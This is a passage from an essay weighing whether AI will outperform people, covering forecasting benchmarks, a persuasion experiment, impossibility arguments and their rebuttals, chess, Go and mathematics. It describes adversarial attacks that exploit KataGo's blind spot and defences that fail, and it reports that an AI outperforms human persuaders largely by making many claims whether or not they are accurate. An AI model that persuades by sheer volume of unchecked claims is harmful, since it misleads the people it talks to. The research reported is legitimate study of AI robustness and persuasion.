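The first part is irreducible error, and only the second depends on the forecaster. Suppose a government has a 70 per cent chance of re-election. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.21, while one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. The perfect forecaster's expected score is less than 5 per cent lower.

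### The prediction about forecasting

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used this kind of reasoning to make the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly when they work in teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes computational limits, intrinsic limits and limits of knowledge, and argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where people's limitations leave a machine plenty of room to do better. He and Kapoor think that many other fields have high irreducible error and that people are already close to that limit.

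Nobody can observe how much error is irreducible. In the election example, a forecast of 70 per cent may be the best anyone can do with published polls. But suppose a better analyst could divide such elections into two equal groups, one in which governments win 90 per cent of the time and one in which they win 50 per cent. Her expected score would be 0.17 rather than 0.21, so some of the original error was reducible. We therefore have to find out from results whether people are near the lowest achievable error.

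Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock, in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, gave another reason to expect people to do well, which is that the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. People did have a clear lead for a while. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions about future events, so that no AI could have learned the answers in training, and expert forecasters beat the best language model. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) had a better Brier score on this test than GPT-4.5, 0.081 against 0.101.

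AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events. However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions.

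Warren Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters were not tested on any of the same questions. He wants a contest in which both get the same questions, information and starting time. Hatch works for Good Judgment, a company built around human superforecasters, so he has an interest in the result, but his objection is sound.

The forecasting platform Metaculus does run contests on shared questions, although Hatch notes that its professional forecasters are not Good Judgment's Superforecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94 per cent of the time. The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter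 of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Most bots are still much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in Astral Codex Ten, reports that people took the first two places and an AI came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to both people and AI systems. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck affects the results a great deal because each tournament has only about fifty questions. Only two of the ten best human entrants in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

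*AI is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. That is premature for their prediction about forecasting, which was that machines would not do much better than trained people. Machines have only just drawn level, which is consistent with that prediction but also with machines going on to overtake people. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027, so the next year or two should help to settle the question.

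### How much better could forecasts get?

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study that supports the idea of a low ceiling on forecasting accuracy. In it, Daniel Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film revenues. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their matches unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. The best forecasters in that study improved on simple guessing by about 0.04 Brier points, whereas Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13, mostly on geopolitical questions.

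Alexander makes three rough estimates of how well any AI could forecast, based on past improvements in forecasting and on how far chess programs have surpassed people. If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that later happened, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent, depending on the estimate. Alexander acknowledges that some of the inputs are guesses, but the numbers illustrate how a machine could be clearly better than everyone else and still far from certain. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

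Forecasts of AI progress provide some evidence that people have not yet reached the lowest possible error. Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasters, both people and AI systems, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open problems in mathematics, that year. If the errors were due to chance alone, some should have been overestimates. But one mistaken view about AI could explain all the misses, so they may not be independent.

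AI systems have also not yet been shown to do well on questions that matter more for decisions, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

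### The prediction about persuasion

People have settled opinions and limited attention, so there may be a limit to how far any argument can move them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people are close to that limit. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

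The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave the debaters considerable help. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected members of the public were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

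| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader's estimated effect was as large as the AI's average.

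Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI's success isn't evidence that its arguments were more truthful.

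In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to one of 18 canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to strangers, and human persuaders may do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

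These experiments undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. If skilled persuaders were already near the limit, an AI could not have shifted opinion about one and a half times as much as the elite debaters, or raised three times as much extra money as the canvassers. The results do not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because people who change their view of a policy or give away a few pence are hardly acting against their own interests. A scam or a ruinous investment would be a better test, but it would be unethical to run.

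### When the machine is only as good

A machine that only matches the quality of people's work can still outcompete them if it is faster or cheaper. Alexander estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question, and he has reported an AI forecast that took five minutes. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. Preseen's system once read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single tournament question.

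At that speed, a company could get forecasts for hundreds of routine decisions that would never justify hiring a team. The forecasts might be no better than a good team's, and the weather a month from now would be just as uncertain, but without them managers would be guessing on most of those decisions.

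## Whether people can find a design that works

Machines will outperform people only if somebody finds a working design, and the laws of physics don't guarantee that anybody will. Some writers take evolution's success as a sign that people will succeed too. Others claim that the search is hopeless, and one group has published what it presents as a mathematical proof of this.

### Why possible things can be out of reach

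AI Impacts uses the last ten minutes of water going over Niagara Falls as an example of a pattern that is possible but that people may never be able to reproduce, for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to turn the phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a list of where all the water was. Second, even with that list, putting the water in place would take finer control than anyone has, and small errors would soon grow until the water flowed differently.

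Hash functions, which scramble a file into a short string of digits, are another example. Anyone can compute the digits from a file, but nobody has a practical way to find a file that produces a given string of digits.

AI Impacts says these difficulties don't seem to apply to superhuman AI, but barely explains why. One reason may be that a copy of the waterfall has to match a single pattern, whereas many different designs might be good at diagnosing illnesses. Designers can also tell when they are getting closer. If a change raises a program's correct diagnoses from 70 to 80 per cent, they can keep it and try another. By contrast, with a good hash function, a file that is wrong by one letter gives digits no closer to the target than a random file would. Still, a series of improvements can end at a design that no small change makes better, so these are reasons for optimism but don't prove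 that people will find a design that works.

People already create human-level intelligence by having children. As AI Impacts concedes, this doesn't show that they could create it in any other form.

### What evolution managed without a designer

The philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument from evolution in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010).

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
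2. If evolution could produce it, people can too, before long.
3. So people will produce it, unless something stops them.

He used "before long" to mean within centuries. The second step relies on evolution having no foresight. It keeps whatever random changes help animals leave offspring, and most of those changes have nothing to do with thinking. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly and drop a bad idea before building it.

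But evolution also produced living cells, and engineers still can't build one from simple chemicals. It had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom considered how much computing a repeat of the search would need in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has up to a million neurons, that makes about 10²⁵ neurons. Suppose a computer needs 1,000 FLOP per second to simulate each neuron, and has one year to replay a billion years of evolution. It would need

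10²⁵ × 1,000 × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second,

or the rated speed of about 5 × 10²¹ of the B200 chips described earlier. This leaves out the cost of simulating the world the insects live in. Nobody will repeat evolution by brute force, so the argument depends on how much of the search engineers can skip. They can probably skip a great deal, because evolution also had to design wings, stomachs and immune systems, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

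Shulman and Bostrom also discuss a selection effect. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in 10²⁰, everyone who asks how likely it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did, because the other planets have nobody to ask. Our own existence may therefore tell us little about how hard it is to find a design for intelligence.

How serious this problem is depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is unsettled. Some philosophers think we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist. This supports the theory that intelligence evolves easily, and largely removes the problem. Others think we should reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist, in which case finding ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved is no evidence either way.

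Some of the evidence avoids the problem. Observers have to descend from animals that became intelligent, but they don't need to share their planet with other intelligent animals. Octopuses solve puzzles, and some crows make tools. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain, so evolution seems to have produced a good deal of intelligence more than once. It has not produced a second species that does mathematics, so the step from clever animals to people could still have been a fluke.

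Even if evolution was lucky, engineers would not need the same luck, because they can study the brains it produced.

### Copying the brain

The most direct way to use those brains would be to copy one in software. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulation of it would be an AI.

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
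2. **Map.** Software follows every nerve fibre from slice to slice and lists the synapses, while people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram is called a connectome.
3. **Model.** Researchers give each neuron and synapse equations for how it responds to signals and how it changes with learning.
4. **Run.** A computer works through the equations, with inputs and outputs that connect the emulation to a body, a simulated world or a keyboard.

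By 2026 researchers had mapped whole insect brains but only small pieces of mammal brains. The FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contained about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. A team from Harvard and Google had mapped a similar amount of human cortex in 2024, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.26 million times larger than that sample, so its images would take up about 1.8 million petabytes at the same resolution.

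Modelling a brain may be harder than mapping it. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986, but they still cannot work out all of its behaviour from the diagram. In a 2023 study, researchers at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, and the signals often did not spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. A photograph of a synapse also doesn't show exactly how strong the synapse is or how it will change.

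Work on the fly is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the fly's connectome into a simple model in which all the neurons follow the same equation. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding when the fly tastes sugar, so a greatly simplified model can apparently still capture some behaviour.

An emulation of an expert would at first only match that expert. It could then outperform people through the advantages of software described earlier, such as speed and exact copying.

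### The claim that nobody can model a brain

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that every project of this kind will fail. Landgrebe is a scientist who founded an AI company, and Smith is a philosopher. Here is their argument, slightly condensed.

1. An artificial general intelligence would have to be at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
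3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
5. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

They mean impossible for any software anyone might ever invent, and they think even a crow's general intelligence is out of reach. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. But they argue that a computer can only run a model that somebody has built or trained, so faster computers will not help if nobody can build or train one that is good enough.

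A complex system, in their sense, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument in terms of ergodicity, a concept from statistics and physics. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all the histories it could have had. In symbols,

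lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X], as T goes to infinity,

where X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is its average across all possible histories. Rolls of a fair die are ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll it once.

Their example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of her money, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with £100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has about 52 pence left. A few enormous winners account for the high average, and about 86 per cent of players lose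 money.

A machine-learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. The mathematical guarantee that it will keep making few errors assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and the world it deals with are both non-ergodic, so no collection of past examples can adequately represent the future.

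Their gamble supports this step only weakly. Wealth in the gamble is non-ergodic, but the odds never change, so a computer could estimate them after watching a few hundred rounds. It could also find a winning strategy, such as staking only a quarter of the player's wealth each round, which multiplies her total by 1.125 or 0.9 and typically gains about 0.6 per cent a round. Landgrebe and Smith fairly say that such a simple example does not generalise to real complex systems. But in that case the computer's difficulty comes from rules that change in ways the past gives no clue to, not from non-ergodicity alone, and people also do badly when rules change like that.

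Even without a guarantee of success, people might still find a design that works. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that are constantly renewed and contain nothing from their training material. ForecastBench is close to such a test because its questions are about future events, and AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on it. Forecasting is only one kind of task, but the future is as open-ended as anything else in Landgrebe and Smith's argument.

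### Their replies to two theoretical arguments

People who think neural networks can do anything a brain does sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem. A simple network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b).

The network multiplies the input x by a table of numbers A, adds b, applies a fixed curve σ to each result, and combines the results using another table C. The theorem is that if σ is continuous and not a polynomial, some network of this form comes as close as we like to any given continuous function on a closed and bounded region. For example, if σ is S-shaped, subtracting one shifted copy of it from another makes a bump, and enough bumps of different heights can approximate the graph of any continuous function.

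Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem has three restrictions. It shows that suitable numbers exist, but not that training on a limited amount of data will find them. It covers fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs, but living things face open and shifting conditions. And it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate.

They are right that the theorem doesn't show that training will succeed, so it doesn't prove that AI will match people. Their other two restrictions seem less serious. The right answer to "Is it open yet?" depends on the time and on what the speakers have been discussing, but a program can take both as input. The answer may then be a stable function of the question and its context, even if it looks unstable as a function of the question alone. Real inputs are also bounded, since a camera image has a limited number of pixels and a conversation has a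 limited length.

They also make three objections to the argument, covered earlier, that a computer can simulate a brain because, by the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, it can simulate any finite physical system. First, the principle is a conjecture, and they think modern physics supports it only in artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, even if the principle is true, a simulation needs the right equations and an exact starting state, and nobody can measure the quantum state of the roughly 10²⁶ particles in a brain. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history of it, which would not help to predict an open environment.

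Landgrebe and Smith add that they do not claim a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. They therefore leave open whether a machine could in principle do what a brain does, but deny that people could ever find the right program.

Their point about measurement would be decisive if an emulation had to match a brain particle by particle, but the earlier point about noise in the brain suggests that most of that detail cannot matter to a brain's skill. An emulation does need the right level of detail, and the worm shows that biologists do not yet know what that is. The objection about a single history is weaker. A skilled doctor's brain also follows only one history and can't predict an open environment, yet she treats her patients well, and a simulation of her brain would only have to do the same.

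### Rapaport's criticisms

William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) replies to Landgrebe and Smith's 2023 book by distinguishing two meanings of "cannot". "We cannot model complex systems" could mean that we don't currently know how, or that there is no way to do it. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport thinks they only offer evidence for the first.

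They compare a thinking machine to a perpetual motion machine, but nobody has found a law that rules out artificial intelligence the way well-established physical laws rule out perpetual motion. They also mention the halting problem but offer no comparable proof. Instead they argue that modelling complex systems would take a mathematical advance greater than the invention of calculus, and they say Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics.

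He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. If so, the impossibility follows from the definition, and they still have to show that intelligence depends on such a system. One of the books they rely on for their account of complex systems describes them as algorithmic.

Rapaport also argues that they set too high a standard. In discussing self-driving cars, they ask for the reliability of a mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement. He thinks imperfect models may even be necessary, because an agent that tried to take everything into account could never act. For example, a balloonist needs to know the temperature of the air in the balloon, and details about every molecule would only get in the way.

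Landgrebe and Smith could reply that small errors in a model of a complex system grow exponentially. But an agent can correct its course as it goes, like the pilot in the earlier discussion of chaos.

Their second premise, that emulating the brain is the only way to build a general intelligence, is probably the most vulnerable. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. Rapaport himself compares the argument to proving that no ladder can reach the moon and forgetting about rockets. He doubted that statistical learning would be enough by itself, and expected researchers to combine it with other methods, such as programs that reason with explicit rules.

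AlphaZero, which was not a model of any player's brain, shows that this can work in a game such as Go. Landgrebe and Smith would call Go a closed system with strict rules, and they have never denied that machines can do well in those. Conversation is a better test, because their book treats mastery of language as beyond machines and has a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". In the persuasion experiments described earlier, an AI that was not built by emulating a brain did better than champion debaters. This shows that a machine can be better than skilled people at part of an open-ended activity without a model of the human nervous system. The exchanges were short and on set topics, so they don't show that machines have mastered conversation in general.

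### A claimed proof that learning from people is intractable

The other main impossibility argument comes from computer science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation. They claim to prove that building a human-like mind by learning from data is still intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow far faster than the complexity of the situations involved. They conclude that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

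They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with the following resources.

- **Data.** She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, b, and the examples contain no errors. Both are written as strings of 0s and 1s, and n is the length of a situation.
- **Methods.** She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
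- **A size limit.** Her finished program can be at most K bits long, as if it had to fit into a certain amount of memory.
- **A solution.** A program that behaves as people do is guaranteed to exist.

Her task is to find a program A for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would look human. She only has to find, with some small probability δ(n), a program that beats random choice by a small margin ε(n). Neither δ(n) nor ε(n) may shrink faster than one divided by a fixed power of n. If there were two possible behaviours and only one was human, a program that was right 51 per cent of the time would be good enough.

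The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle that van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples that each pair a string with a 0 or a 1, and is told that either a short and efficient program predicts the digit from the string perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The problem is to say which. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable.

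Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could run it on the examples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program did clearly better than guessing, the perfect program must exist, and if repeated attempts all failed, it almost certainly doesn't. That would solve the puzzle quickly, but no fast solution to it exists, so she can't have a fast method for her own task.

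Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the near future will be a "decoy", a system that looks human in casual tests but fails careful ones. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because quickly making and joining the pieces would itself be the fast method that the theorem rules out.

### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof uses D in two senses. D starts out as the distribution of situations and human behaviour, but in the proof it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof needs the second meaning because Dr. Ingenia's method has to work on the strings in the puzzle, which have no connection with people. But a method could be good at learning human behaviour and useless on those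 strings.

He reads the theorem as showing that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. Computer scientists had known roughly this since the 1980s. If the right response to each situation were the output of a hash function, no practical method could learn it from examples. But people do not behave like that. Their chess moves, for example, at least follow the rules of chess.

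Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on photographs in ImageNet, a collection used to train image-recognition programs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter or darker than a certain level, which is trivial.

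Van Rooij and colleagues say their result sets a minimum for the difficulty of the real problem, because they gave Dr. Ingenia better conditions than any real engineer has. Her perfect data does make her task easier. But they also require her method to work for every distribution, not just the one people produce, and since this makes her task harder, the result is no longer a minimum.

They also stress that the theorem covers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is far too weak, since it still allows strings of nonsense that no person would ever produce.

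He considers how someone might repair the proof. People can carry out complicated procedures, including encryption, so some human behaviour may be impossible to learn. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key that is missing from the data, no program will learn to predict the result. But no other person could predict it either, so the failure isn't interesting. If the data include the key or the steps written on paper, learning may become easy. A successful repair would need a precise definition of human-like behaviour and an argument that the unlearnable parts matter.

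It would also have to account for built-in assumptions, which the no-free-lunch theorems show are important. The networks that solved ImageNet were built on the assumption that neighbouring parts of an image belong together. Children, too, learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably because evolution gave their brains suitable assumptions. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution needed an enormous search to find those assumptions, and that engineers may not find them so easily. This is a reasonable worry, but the theorem does not show how much searching remains.

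Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he allows that people may never find the right assumptions to build in.

Even a correct version of the theorem would cover only machines that learn to act like people from examples of what people do. Outperforming people often requires acting differently from them. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Programs can learn in a similar way wherever a computer can check the results, such as when they write formal proofs or software that has to pass a set of tests.

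## Tasks on which machines have already overtaken people

Programs overtook the best people at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, and in 2026 AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The board games are useful cases because enough time has passed to see what happened after the machines won. The mathematics is closer to paid work, but experts are still checking much of it.

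### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, with two wins, three draws and one loss. It used 480 custom-made chess chips, so Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, suggests that Kasparov was in effect playing a large team. Nine years later Deep Fritz, a program running on an ordinary desktop computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik with two wins and four draws.

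Chess organisations measure strength with Elo ratings. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a draw counts as half a point. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the free program Stockfish has about 3,600 on the lists that rank chess programs. With a gap of 700 points, the weaker side can expect fewer than two points from 100 games. This is only a rough comparison, because programs get their ratings by playing each other, not people.

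Machines' lead over people in chess is still far smaller than their lead in arithmetic. Newman estimates that a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. He argues that the lead in chess is smaller because chess depends partly on recognising patterns, which brains do well, and partly on working through thousands of possible continuations, which they do badly.

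For some years after 1997, a person with a chess program could play better than the program alone. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a 2005 online tournament that was open to any combination of people and machines. They used ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had programs. Kasparov later wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer in the same event, was no match for a strong player with a laptop.

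The advantage that teams of people and chess programs had over programs playing alone seems to have gradually disappeared, though nobody knows exactly when. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 tournament the teams won 53 games and the programs playing alone won 42, but those totals depend on how many of each took part. In a similar event in 2017, a program playing alone came first and the best team came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult any program, nearly every game in recent world championship finals has been a draw. A person's help therefore rarely changes the result now, but a draw is probably the best anyone can get against perfect play, so useful help might not show up in the score.

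If people stopped adding anything to chess programs' play around 2017, that was about 20 years after a machine first beat the best human player. Genewein and colleagues would say that chess programs passed the "human obsolescence" test around 2017.

### Go and the attacks on KataGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that AlphaGo had given about a one in 10,000 chance. A later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to none.

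KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's neural network to predict its replies, so it learned KataGo's particular mistakes without becoming good at Go in general.

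A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lets the Go program KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not detect the danger until the ring is beyond saving, although a decent amateur would notice it in time.

The attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at settings that make it superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used the same trick to win 14 out of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

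Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had added examples of the attack to its training, but a newly trained attacker still won 91 per cent of games. New attackers won 81 per cent against a version that had been through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 per cent against a system with a different type of neural network. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but none held up against a new attacker.

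Whether KataGo dominates Go depends on how we define the task. It dominates people who play as they normally do, but not opponents who are allowed to study it beforehand and choose the positions where it is weakest. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost twice to the same trick would look out for it in the third game. KataGo's network does not change while it plays, so it can keep losing in the same way.

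It apparently took another machine to find a reliable way of beating KataGo. The standard for dominance is performance against experts without advanced AI, and by that standard KataGo was ahead until the researchers published the trick. But once people know such a trick, they can use it without the machine that found it. Weaknesses like this matter little in weather forecasting, where nobody is trying to make the forecaster fail, but a great deal in computer security or litigation. A machine that does better than people in 97 cases out of 100 has not overtaken them at a job where an opponent can pick the other three.

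### Mathematics, from set problems to open ones

The research institute Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from problems whose answers a computer can check. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that when Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected set, a score of 97.6 per cent. Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer, the best system in 2025 would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

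Those problems already had known answers, and progress on open problems was slower at first. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported lukewarm results from a test on research-level questions, and the mathematician Daniel Litt had expected only two or three clearly correct solutions from public models. In May, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, an OpenAI model became the first language model to resolve a somewhat famous problem, Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

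OpenAI followed this in August with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The systems had still done something new with those ideas, but the results were less independent of human work than OpenAI had first implied.

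### Which Navier–Stokes problem OpenAI addressed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. It is one of seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The official version lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem.

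- **A and B:** with no outside force, the flow always stays smooth. A is about unlimited space and B about space that repeats like a wallpaper pattern.
- **C and D:** with some smooth outside force, the flow can break down, in the same two kinds of space.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claimed a proof of statements C and D of the problem, under which smooth solutions can break down. In the construction, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that narrows and speeds up without limit while its total energy stays finite. Anyone can choose a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force would normally become infinite too. The hard part is finding a flow for which the enormous terms in the equation cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

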